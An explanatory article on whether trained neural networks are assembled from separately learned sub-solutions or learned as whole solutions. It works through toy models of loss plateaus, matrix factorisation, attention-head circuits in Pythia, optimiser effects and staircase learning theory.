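# Whether trained neural networks are built from separately learned sub-solutions

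## What it means for a network to be built from sub-solutions

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. The stored numbers are the network's weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

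Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and improves them with the help of a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $L_x(\theta)$ for the loss on one example $x$, the loss on the whole data is the average $L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x[L_x(\theta)]$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers this average in many small steps:

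$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss along each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The rule uses only the slope at the current weights, so it has no information about better solutions farther away.

Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A loss curve plots the loss against training time, for all the data or a chosen subset, and a plateau is a stretch where the loss hardly falls. The curve shows how well the network performs at each moment, but not how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out by working backwards from the weights to the computation. Emmanuel Ameisen, who does this work at the AI company Anthropic, compared it with biology on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*. He said researchers look for parts that become active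 in certain contexts, then turn one off (ablation) to see whether the model stops doing what they thought that part did.

Such work suggests that a network may contain smaller solutions. A sub-solution is a computation inside the network that lowers the loss on some inputs and can be described separately from the rest of the network. A network that continues English text might have one sub-solution that closes open quotation marks and another that makes verbs agree with their subjects. A sub-solution's circuit is the set of weights and units that carries it out.

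### One picture, several claims

The 2023 essay *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* gives an early version of this picture, in which gradient descent finds a circuit that lowers the loss, mostly keeps it, and continues searching until it finds another. The essay argues that this is likely because a greedy search should find two small circuits much sooner than one large one. Some later circuits may be connecting components, which take the outputs of earlier circuits as inputs. If a task has two solutions of similar difficulty, the network may learn both as redundant circuits, each able to solve much of the task alone.

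Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put a version of this into a formula. They write the network at training time $t$ as a sum of units,

$$\mathcal{N}_t(x)=\sum_i q_i(x,t),\qquad q_i(x,t)=\mathbf{1}\{t\ge\tau_i \text{ and } x\in A_i\}\; f_i\big(x,\{q_r(x,t): r\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)\}\big)$$

Each $q_i$ is a quantum, a reusable computation that the network is assumed to acquire suddenly and that each input either needs or does not need. The bracket after $\mathbf{1}$ means that the quantum contributes only after it is acquired at $\tau_i$, and only on the inputs $A_i$ that need it. The quantum computes the function $f_i$, using the outputs of the other quanta in $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$. Minniti and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and have not yet tried it on natural language.

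People who talk about networks made of circuits tend to assert several things at once:

1. The finished network has parts.
2. Training produced the parts at different times.
3. The parts are independent of one another.
4. Later components connect earlier ones.
5. One can count the parameters in use part by part.

The later claims all depend on the first, which doesn't imply any of them. For example, a network could have parts that all formed in the same stretch of training. The parts also don't have to be individual neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for them in subspaces, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, and argue that a network can be modular there even if every neuron has several functions.

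A loss curve that falls in stages isn't enough to establish the second claim, because a single solution that improves in bursts would produce the same curve.

The formula contains no independence condition. Minniti and colleagues assume that the time needed to acquire a quantum depends on which others the network already has, so they accept claims 1, 2 and 4 but reject one reading of claim 3. Claims 3 and 4 are also in tension, because a component that takes another's output as its input can hardly be independent of it.

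The fifth claim concerns the effective parameter count, the number of parameters that a solution constrains, which can be far below the number of weights in the network. *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, a blog post, treats a network as a bucket of circuits and adds up the complexities of the circuits learned so far to get the total complexity. The post acknowledges that this leaves out dependence between circuits, gradual learning, and problems with the notion of a circuit itself. The sum could be wrong even for a network with clear parts, because it would count twice any weights that two parts share.

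### Three senses of independence

The word "independent" also has three meanings here. A sub-solution is separately useful if it lowers the loss even when the others are absent. It is separately acquired if the network learns it at a time and speed that do not depend on the others. It is separately removable if deleting it from the trained network leaves the others working.

An invented task pulls these apart. A network sees a photograph of a parcel label with two printed numbers, the parcel's size and the distance it has to travel, and must predict the postage. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a large parcel and $-1$ for a small one, and let $d$ be $+1$ for far and $-1$ for near, with each value equally common. Prices count from the average, and the loss is half the mean squared error. One part of the network supplies $s$ with strength $\alpha$, the other supplies $d$ with strength $\beta$, and both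 strengths start at zero. Whether the distance part counts as independent turns on the pricing rule and the wiring:

| Arrangement | Separately useful | Separately acquired | Separately removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges add, each part has its own weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Charges add, both parts share one digit reader | yes | no | no |
| Distance multiplies, each part has its own weights | no | no | yes |
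| Distance multiplies, shared reader, distance part has its own training labels | no | yes | no |

Take first a price that is a plain sum, $y=s+d$, and a network that outputs $\alpha s+\beta d$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the distance part grows at the rate

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=(1-\beta)+\rho\,(1-\alpha)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between size and distance in the data. The first row of the table assumes $\rho=0$. Then $\alpha$ drops out, and the distance part grows at the same pace whatever the size part is doing. On its own it cuts the loss from 1 to ½, and deleting it leaves the size part untouched. A little correlation is enough to spoil this. If large parcels tend to go far, with $\rho=½$, the distance part starts at speed 1.5 while the size part is missing and at speed 1 once the size part is complete, because at first it also gets credit for what size would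 explain. It stays useful and removable, but its acquisition is no longer separate.

In the second row the charges still add, but both parts use the same weights to read the printed digits. The distance part can still lower the loss alone. However, whichever part is learned first speeds up learning of the other, because it leaves a working digit reader in place. Deleting the whole distance circuit, including the reader, cuts off the size part's input, while deleting only the weights after the reader can spare the size part. Whether the distance circuit counts as removable therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, which is a real difficulty with removability as a test.

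For the third row the pricing rule changes: distance now widens the gap between large and small parcels, $y=s(1+½d)$. A large parcel costs 1.5 above the average if it goes far and 0.5 above if it stays near, and a small parcel costs the same amounts below. Distance by itself gives no hint of whether the price is high or low. The network outputs $\alpha s(1+\beta d)$, and the rate becomes

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=\alpha\,(½-\alpha\beta)$$

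This is zero as long as $\alpha$ is zero, so the distance part cannot start until the size part has. Yet in the finished network, setting $\beta$ to zero does not affect the size part. The distance part here is a small connecting component.

The fourth row needs an artificial setup. The multiplying rule stays, but the distance part, including its digit reader, is trained on its own labels ("near" and "far"), and the price error is blocked from changing it. The size part then uses that reader. In this setup, the size part has no effect on when the distance part forms. If only the price error counts as the loss, the distance part is useless by itself, and deleting it also breaks the size part, which depends on its reader. Ordinary training would rarely produce this case, because gradient descent on the price strengthens only what immediately lowers the price error. Usefulness and acquisition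 are therefore distinct, though training tends to link them. Removability depends mostly on which weights the parts share.

Ablation can be misleading when circuits are redundant. Deleting one of two such circuits may barely change the loss, because the other still does the same job, even though the deleted circuit was separately useful.

### The whole-solution alternative

Many settings of the weights fit the training data. On the rival view, training ends at one of them because that solution as a whole scores best on some standard, usually said to be simplicity. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, traces this idea to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s measured the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that describes it and gave more credence to hypotheses with shorter programs.

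*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) sets out an argument for how a network could come to favour simple solutions without assembling them piece by piece. It considers a crude procedure called guess-and-check, which draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until it does. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and simple functions have exponentially more settings than complicated ones. If a fraction $p$ of all settings computes the function behind the data, the procedure takes about $1/p$ guesses or fewer on average. It has in effect chosen among about $1/p$ candidates, so by standard learning theory the number of examples it needs to generalise grows only with $\log(1/p)$. Each guess sets all the weights at once, so no part of the solution is learned before another. The volume hypothesis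 adds that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data fill a large share of the space. Gradient descent would then find good solutions for much the same reason as random guessing does. Researchers still dispute how much gradient descent contributes beyond this.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) judge a solution by a trade-off between the length of its own description and the length of the data's description when the solution is used to encode it. More data can justify a more complex solution, so the favoured solution changes from a simple shortcut to something richer as the amount of data grows. Someone who sees only the network's behaviour might mistake this series of whole solutions for an accumulation of parts.

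On this view, the parts that researchers name are only a way of describing the weights. Two papers give it some support. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits can reproduce one network's behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit can support several interpretations. *Deep learning as program synthesis* raises the problem that if the weights change smoothly from a network that lacks a subroutine to one that has it, the behaviour changes smoothly too, so no point on the path is the one where the subroutine arrived. If so, the $\tau_i$ in the formula of Minniti and colleagues are partly a matter of convention.

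The rival whole-solution picture is also incomplete until someone chooses a language for measuring description length, because "simplest" has no meaning without one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) counts this choice as part of the assumption. Without it, the whole-solution picture predicts very little.

The whole-solution picture also doesn't have to deny that networks have parts. The simplest program for a task may contain subroutines, and *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues both that training searches for simple programs and that those programs consist of small reusable pieces. Finding parts in the finished weights therefore cannot settle the matter. Redundant circuits are stronger evidence for sub-solutions, since the simplest solution is unlikely to do the same job twice. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* identifies what is probably the crux, which is whether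 one can tell which of two solutions training will produce by inspecting the finished solutions. The whole-solution picture implies that one can. The sub-solution picture, at least in its stronger forms, implies that one has to work out what the network learns in the first tenth of training, then what it learns next given that, and so on to the end.

### Why the answer matters

Reverse engineering a network begins with decomposing it into parts, a step that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) places before description and validation. If the parts are real, a researcher can study one circuit and expect the result to hold under a different method. If they are not, two careful teams may produce different but accurate maps of the same network. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* explains why the question matters to people who want to predict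 what a training run will produce. If early circuits survive, inspecting a model halfway through training gives some information about the finished model, and an early correction may last, but if later training removes those circuits, a model that passes a check halfway through may still fail it at the end.

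## What counts as a single sub-solution: parts that only work together

Anyone who divides a network into sub-solutions needs a rule for where one ends and the next begins. A chain of ten operations could count as one or as ten. One useful rule goes by partial credit. List the pieces of a computation and let $L(S)$ be the loss when only the pieces in the set $S$ are in place. A computation with $K$ pieces is an atomic sub-solution if

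$$L(S)\ge L(\varnothing)\ \text{ for every incomplete } S,\qquad L(\{1,\dots,K\})<L(\varnothing)$$

An incomplete set earns nothing, so training cannot reward the pieces one at a time.

The parcel example with the multiplying rule fails this test, because size lowers the loss alone and the network can learn it first. Another pricing rule passes. Let the price be $y=sd$, so that large parcels cost more than average if they go far and small ones if they stay near, and let the network output $\alpha s\cdot\beta d$. The loss is $½(1-\alpha\beta)^2$, and gradient descent gives

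$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=\beta\,(1-\alpha\beta),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\alpha\,(1-\alpha\beta)$$

If either strength is zero, the loss stays at ½ whatever the value of the other. If both are slightly above zero, both grow. "No partial credit" therefore means that having only some of the pieces doesn't lower the loss. Having all of them weakly does lower it slightly, and gradient descent depends on this. At strengths of 0.01, each piece grows about a hundred times more slowly than it would if it could lower the loss alone. This produces an S-shaped loss curve, with a long plateau, a sudden drop and a levelling off. A single weight with loss $½(1-\alpha)^2$ learns fastest at the start and has no plateau.

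### Fitting a rank-1 matrix

The parcel network already has the right input features and only has to turn them up. A fuller model also has to find the right directions. Its target is a grid of numbers with entries $a_ib_j$, built from two fixed vectors $a$ and $b$. Such a matrix has rank 1, which means that all its rows are multiples of one row. The network has two vectors of its own, $x$ and $y$, which start at random, and it outputs the grid $x_iy_j$. The loss is

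$$L=\tfrac12\sum_{ij}(a_ib_j-x_iy_j)^2=\tfrac12|a|^2|b|^2-(a\cdot x)(b\cdot y)+\tfrac12|x|^2|y|^2$$

and gradient descent with very small steps moves the vectors by

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=(b\cdot y)\,a-|y|^2x,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}=(a\cdot x)\,b-|x|^2y$$

Each equation has a term that pulls the vector towards its target and a term that shrinks it. The pull on $x$ has strength $b\cdot y$, so it depends on how far $y$ already points along $b$. Write $u$ for the length of $x$ along $a$, $v$ for the length of $y$ along $b$, and $s=|a||b|$. Then

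$$\frac{du}{dt}=s\,v-|y|^2u,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=s\,u-|x|^2v$$

The useful component of each vector grows in proportion to the other's. Everything else in $x$ and $y$ only shrinks.

The curve has four phases. In 100 dimensions a random vector typically has only about a tenth of its length along any given direction, so at first nearly all of $x$ and $y$ is useless. As that part shrinks, the loss falls towards $½s^2$, the loss of a network that outputs zeros. (The decay would be exponential if one vector kept its length. Because both shrink together, it slows down.)

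During the plateau that follows, the vectors are short and the shrinking terms are weak, so the sum $u+v$ grows like $e^{st}$ while the difference $u-v$ decays. The two components end up with the same sign and size, and if both are negative, the minus signs cancel in the product. The loss curve looks flat even though the components are growing exponentially, because they improve the loss by only $suv$, and $u$ and $v$ are both still small.

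Once the useful components dominate, the strength of the solution, $p=uv$, follows a logistic equation:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p\,(s-p),\qquad L=\tfrac12(s-p)^2$$

This produces the fast fall in loss and then the levelling off, during which the remaining gap $s-p$ shrinks like $e^{-2st}$. With $s=1$ and a starting strength of 0.0001, $p$ takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9, by which point the loss has fallen by 99%. Making the starting strength a hundred times smaller adds 2.3 units to the wait before the fall but doesn't change the fall itself.

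### Higher ranks and attention heads

A matrix of rank $k$ is a sum of $k$ such grids, and the network gets $k$ pairs of vectors to fit it. In runs with 100-dimensional vectors, a rank-10 target gives the same sequence with a longer plateau. At rank 100, the maximum, the plateau disappears, and the loss goes straight from its first fall into a long, slow decline. This happens because a full-rank target responds to every direction, so every vector gets a useful gradient from the first step. A rank-1 target responds to only one direction in a hundred, and a random vector has very little component along it. The learned vectors only have to span the same space as the target's vectors, not match them one by one. They also grow at different speeds, which makes any drop in the loss more gradual.

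If that explanation were right, the plateau would shorten steadily as the rank rises, but it is longer at rank 10. The size of the starting weights also matters. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) describe in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* how gradient descent from very small weights learns a matrix's main directions one at a time, with pauses in between. Each direction is still a product of two factors, and a smooth total can hide that.

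Attention heads are a natural place to look for atomic sub-solutions. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use them to move information between positions in a text. A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. Call the product of the first pair $M=AB$ and of the second pair $N=CD$, and let $M^*$ and $N^*$ be the targets. A toy version leaves out the softmax, the step that turns a head's scores into shares adding up to one, and uses the loss

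$$L=\|M^*\otimes N^*-M\otimes N\|^2=\text{const}-2\langle M^*,M\rangle\langle N^*,N\rangle+\|M\|^2\|N\|^2$$

where the angle brackets measure the overlap of two matrices. Gradient descent then gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=2\,\langle N^*,N\rangle\,M^*B^{\top}-2\,\|N\|^2\,MB^{\top}$$

The useful first term contains the overlap between the other pair and its target. This overlap starts near zero and can be negative, in which case training pushes $A$ the wrong way. However, flipping the signs of both $M$ and $N$ leaves the head unchanged, so there is usually a valid solution nearby. Runs with rank-2 matrices show a plateau and then a sudden drop.

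*Focus and Dilution* (2026) derives a similar delay for an attention layer that starts from small weights. The query and key weights barely change in the first stage of training because the leading term of their gradient vanishes when all weights are zero.

Unlike the four matrices in the toy head, real components play different roles. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The loss plateaued before dropping. When they retrained the network starting with its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols) and trained query and key weights, the plateau vanished. It remained when they supplied the trained embeddings without the attention weights, or when they supplied the trained MLP (the layer that processes each position separately). During the original plateau, the attention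 had also moved gradually towards the right positions. So the network needs all these components, but finding the right positions takes most of the time.

### How general the S-shaped curve is

A few informal runs have trained the vector model with a different loss, weight decay or a different optimiser, but nobody has followed them up with a systematic study. Cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. With this loss, there were two plateaus at rank 2 and still none at full rank, while at rank 10 training had trouble reaching the best possible loss. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, prolonged the exponential phase. The largest change came from Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into steps) that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, the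 plateau returned at rank 100 in every run. Several vectors often grew towards the same target until one turned towards another target, which may explain the delay. In a separate rank-1 run, AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, only made training faster.

The paper on this model leaves two questions open: whether some S-shaped curves have nothing to do with several components, and whether some low-rank tasks with several components give no S-shaped curve. A single weight $w$ can produce an S-shaped curve. Take an output of $1/(1+e^{-w})$, a target of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, and start at $w=-10$. The output function is almost flat there, so the weight hardly moves and the loss stays on a plateau for about 22,000 units of time. Most of the fall in the loss then takes about 40. Softmax can create flat regions of this kind, so Gopalani and Hu used attention without it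 in their main experiments to exclude that cause. A plateau alone is therefore weak evidence of an atomic sub-solution. The answer to the second question depends on the optimiser, which the last part of this section discusses.

### Counting the parts of a real circuit

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) counts the pieces of real circuits by ablation in Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints. The procedure takes a checkpoint from just after a capability appears, deletes attention heads one at a time, and defines $K$ as the number of heads whose removal alone destroys the capability. For copying a repeated passage, $K$ is 2 in the smallest model. One head looks at the previous token (a word or piece of a word), and the other, an induction head, uses that information to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

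Dong then proposes a law for the rate $J$ at which a circuit forms:

$$J=N\times\nu\times\sigma(c)\times e^{-\beta K}-D$$

Here $N$ is the number of free sites, such as uncommitted heads, and $\nu$ is the rate of attempts during training. The drive $\sigma(c)$ depends on the share $c$ of relevant examples in the data, $\beta$ sets how sharply the chance of success falls with each added part, and $D$ is the rate at which training destroys what it has built. The exponential comes from multiplying probabilities. If all $K$ parts must form in the same attempt and each forms independently with probability $q$, the chance that they all form is $q^K=e^{-\beta K}$, with $\beta=-\ln q$.

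Experiments on Pythia tested $N$ and $\sigma(c)$ separately. The 70-million-parameter model never learned to copy in 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26% of the data or less, but did in 4 of 5 runs at 28%. Long training on other text used up the free heads, after which the model could no longer learn copying from the same mixture. Resetting the query and key weights restored its ability to learn copying in all six runs, while resetting the value and output weights restored it in none. This fits Gopalani and Hu's finding that the search for positions is the slow part.

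This law explains the plateau differently from the rank-1 model. In the rank-1 model, the growth of the useful components reinforces itself, and the starting weights determine how long the plateau lasts. In Dong's account, near misses do not accumulate, and the plateau ends only when a coincidence occurs. Dong's toy transformers showed both patterns. On an easy task, the plateau's length varied by only about 7% between runs. On harder tasks, it became nearly memoryless, meaning that the time already spent on the plateau gave almost no information about the time left. The gradual attention progress that Gopalani and Hu measured looks more like the rank-1 model.

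The coincidence account assumes mixing, which means that while the network is on the plateau, random training steps explore the available weights thoroughly enough for the standard theory of rare escapes to apply. As Dong notes, nobody has proved this for transformers. Memoryless waits follow from mixing, but observing them does not prove it.

The cleanest test uses sparse parity, the task of saying whether a few hidden positions in a long bit string contain an odd number of ones. Dong proves that knowing only some of the relevant bits gives no better than a fifty-fifty chance of answering correctly. Dong trained some parts of a circuit in advance and timed how long the rest took to learn. With three parts missing, the median time was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part one and 5,412 for a five-part one. The time seems to depend on the number of missing parts and not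 the size of the circuit. But the 95% intervals all span at least 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of size.

In Pythia, Dong examined 32 cases in which a capability had at least two necessary parts. Removing one part left a median of 17% of the capability, whereas 50 to 83% would remain if each part contributed an equal share. Removing a random other head left all of it. This evidence is weakened by how the parts were selected, since a head counts as a part only if removing it destroys the capability. Ablation also tests only the finished circuit, and a head that is necessary there may have been useful on its own earlier in training.

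In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took attention patterns from a Pythia checkpoint just after a capability appeared and pasted them into the checkpoint just before. This made the capability appear early. Repeating a passage needed both a previous-token head and a copying head. The gain grew with the number of heads they pasted in, so it seems that having some of the parts gives a partial benefit rather than none, although the earlier checkpoint may already have contained weak versions of the missing parts.

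The count can go wrong in two ways. In one of Dong's toy tasks the network had to add up the $K$ preceding numbers, $z_t=z_{t-1}+\dots+z_{t-K}$. Subtracting the same formula for the previous position gives

$$z_t=2z_{t-1}-z_{t-K-1}$$

which needs only two numbers however large $K$ is. From $K=3$ upwards the networks learned this shortcut, and the median wait stopped rising: 300, 1,738, 1,175, 938 and 962 steps for $K$ from 2 to 6. Dong withdrew those results as measurements of the cost per part. The other failure comes from redundant circuits. By the end of training in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, no single head was necessary for copying, so the method returned $K=0$ for a capability that worked 95% of the time.

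Adding one more part multiplied the wait by at least 11 in the toy parity task, but by only about 1.26 in the Pythia language models, based on Dong's estimate of $\beta\approx0.23$. The proposed explanation is staged assembly: parts that are useful alone form early, and partial progress goes unrewarded only in the last step, when the parts are joined. For example, the previous-token head appears before the induction head. Dong measured the ratio of copying's arrival time to its precursor's in five Pythia models, fixed it at 1.241, and used it to predict the arrival of copying in six others with a median error of 5%.

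If circuits are usually learned in stages, then $K$ overstates the size of the atomic unit. The copying circuit needs both of its parts, but the previous-token head is useful on its own, and the induction head is a connecting component built on it. The pair therefore isn't atomic by the partial-credit test. Dong's models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, so we don't know how large the joint step is in much larger models.

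### Task, architecture or optimiser

It remains unclear what "atomic" describes, but the rank-1 matrix example shows that it can't be a property of the task alone. If the network has one free weight $W_{ij}$ for each entry of the grid instead of the product $x_iy_j$, then $dW/dt=A-W$, where $A$ is the target, and the error shrinks exponentially from the first step. The task is the same, but learning each entry now reduces the error independently of the others.

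Parity is a better candidate for a task that is atomic in itself, but whether it is atomic still depends on the data. Dong's proof assumes that each bit is equally likely to be one or zero. If each bit is instead a one three quarters of the time, and the task is to compute the parity of three of them, always guessing "odd" is right in 56% of cases. A network that reads just one of the three relevant bits can be right in 62.5%, so learning an incomplete set of bits can still improve accuracy.

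Architecture changes how hard the pieces are to find. Baherwani and colleagues trained networks to map 16 random bits to 16 outputs, each the parity of three fixed input bits. A one-layer transformer learned the outputs abruptly, one after another. It learned them smoothly and almost at once when a bias towards the right positions was added to its attention scores. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the task about ten times faster than the transformer, but did worse on a task with a repeating local pattern. The way the same attention layer is parameterized also matters. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which merging the query and key matrices into one markedly changed the course of learning.

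Optimisers can remove the plateau while leaving the network as it is. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, study a product of $m$ factors of equal strength. Under gradient descent the strength $p$ of the product grows as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=m\,p^{\,2-2/m}\,(s-p)$$

which for $m=2$ is the logistic equation of the rank-1 model. SignGD keeps only the sign of each gradient and ignores its size. Muon, an optimiser that developers now use for very large language models, gives every direction in a weight matrix's update the same size. In this model both reduce to $dp/dt=m\,p^{\,1-1/m}$ until $p$ reaches its target. With $s=1$, their formulas give these times for $p$ to reach one half:

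| Factors | Gradient descent, each factor starts at 0.1 | Gradient descent, starts at 0.01 | Muon or SignGD, starts at 0.1 | Muon or SignGD, starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The units of time differ between the methods, so only the trends are comparable. Under gradient descent, a weaker start slows learning a little with two factors and a great deal with four. Under Muon or SignGD, it causes almost no delay. Rhee and colleagues found the same in two-factor experiments, where Muon strengthened all the main directions of a matrix at the same rate, without a slow escape from the start. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that an idealised version of Muon learns all the heads of a simplified attention layer at the same time. These results also provide an example for the second open question,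 since they show that a low-rank task with several components need not give a plateau.

In Sabanayagam and Lucey's approximation, Adam behaves like SignGD until the gradients become smaller than the constant in its formula that prevents division by zero, and like gradient descent below that. The approximation doesn't explain why Adam brought the plateau back at rank 100, but it assumes that the factors already point in the right directions, which leaves out any competition between vectors. A missing plateau also doesn't guarantee better training. Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026), in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, found that Muon did not consistently beat AdamW on low-rank matrices.

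An optimiser can only enlarge a training signal that already exists. In the two-vector model, $x$ gets a nonzero gradient as soon as $y$ has any useful component, and Muon turns even a small gradient into a full-sized update. In parity with fair bits, the average gradient towards any predictor that reads an incomplete set of bits is exactly zero, so the optimiser would enlarge only the noise from random batches of examples. Whether an incomplete set of parts gets any training signal therefore depends on the data and on how the architecture divides the computation. The optimiser and the starting weights determine whether there is a plateau and how long it lasts.

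## Why sub-solutions are learned one after another

A network that needs several sub-solutions often finishes one before it gets far with the next. Theorists have derived this order for several simple kinds of network, and their derivations point to two causes. The sub-solutions may all start growing at once, with some growing faster, or a later one may get almost no training signal until an earlier one is in place. The loss curve can have steps in both cases, but the sub-solutions are learned separately only in the first.

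### Different speeds in a deep linear network

A deep linear network multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinearity between them. With two matrices, the output is $W_2W_1x$, which a single matrix could also compute. Training is still nonlinear because each matrix's gradient depends on the other matrix. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the full course of this training for certain starting weights.

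They divide the task into modes. A mode is a pattern in the inputs paired with the output pattern it predicts, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together in the data. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weaker one robins from canaries. The network represents each mode by a strength $a$ in the first layer and a strength $b$ in the second, which follow

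$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, their product $p=ab$ obeys the logistic equation of the rank-1 model. Starting from $p_0$, its solution and the time it takes to reach half of $s$ are

$$p(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/p_0-1)\,e^{-2st}},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(s/p_0-1)}{2s}$$

If two modes have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the strong mode is half learned at time $\ln(3999)/8\approx1.04$ and the weak one at $\ln(999)/2\approx3.45$. When the strong mode reaches 90% of its final strength, at time 1.31, the weak mode is at only 1.4% of its own. The weak mode doesn't pass 10% until time 2.35. Between those two times the loss, which started at 8.5, stays near 0.5.

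During that wait the weights are close to a saddle, a point where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction but the loss falls if the weights move in some directions and rises if they move in others. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle because raising $a$ and $b$ together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. At another saddle, the strong mode is fully learned and has no error left to correct, but the weak mode is still on a plateau like the rank-1 model's. Training passes near one saddle and then the next, a pattern researchers call saddle-to-saddle learning. The loss of a deep linear network has no poor local minima, so training can stall for a long time but won't settle at a bad solution. A network with only $N$ hidden units ends up learning the $N$ strongest modes.

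The modes are exactly independent here because of two assumptions. The inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable, so fitting one input pattern does not change the error on another. The starting weights also give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer. The loss then splits into

$$L=\tfrac12\sum_k (s_k-a_kb_k)^2$$

and no term contains two modes. Removing the strong mode from the task would not make the weak one arrive any earlier or later. The modes form a sequence only because they run the same race at different speeds.

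Random starting weights don't satisfy the second assumption. The modes overlap in the hidden units, and the equations gain extra terms that push the modes apart. Saxe and colleagues simulated this with 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. From small random weights, the formula still gave a reasonable approximation of when each mode rose, both in a linear network and in one with tanh units, whose response flattens for large inputs. Saxe and colleagues expect the match for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

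### Staircases, where one term makes the next learnable

Now let the input be $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the target depend on three of them, whose positions the network has to discover. Compare

$$f=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad g=x_1x_2x_3$$

In this coding a product of bits gives their parity, so $g$ is a sparse parity task. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved that $f$ is easier to learn than $g$, even though it contains $g$ and two further terms, for very wide two-layer networks in the mean-field regime, where each unit contributes a small share of the output and its weights can move far from their starting values. These networks can learn $f$ from a number of examples proportional to $d$, but that many examples are not enough for $g$. A method that only fits weights to a fixed set of features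 needs at least on the order of $d^3$ examples for either target, so the advantage on $f$ comes from the features that the network forms during training.

The gradients of a single hidden unit show why. Suppose the unit starts with a weight of about $1/\sqrt d$ on each bit. The gradient on $w_1$ from the term $x_1$ is at full strength from the first step, because bit 1 alone predicts part of the target. The gradient on $w_2$ from $x_1x_2$ is proportional to $w_1$, so it is weak until $w_1$ has grown. The gradient on $w_3$ from $x_1x_2x_3$ is proportional to $w_1w_2$. Learning each bit therefore makes the next one easier to learn. When the target is $g$ alone, the gradient on each of the three weights is proportional to the product of the other two, which is initially only about $1/d$, and all three have to grow together.

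The three terms of $f$ are separately useful, because they are uncorrelated and so each lowers the loss by ½ whichever of the others are present. But they are not independent in the sense of being separately acquired, since the network takes far longer to learn $x_1x_2x_3$ without $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a general measure called the leap. Write the target as a sum of products of bits, put the products in some order, and count how many new bits each one adds. The leap is the largest of these counts, for the order that keeps it smallest. If $S_i$ is the set of bits in the $i$-th product, then

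$$\mathrm{Leap}=\min_{\text{orders}}\ \max_i\ \big|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\big|$$

They conjecture that training with a fresh example at every step takes about $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps. Each step updates $d$ weights per unit, so the total computing time grows as $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap},\,2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps at $d=1{,}000$ |
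|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $d$ | a thousand |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | $d$ | a thousand |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $d^2$ | a million |
| $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 3 | $d^2$ | a million |
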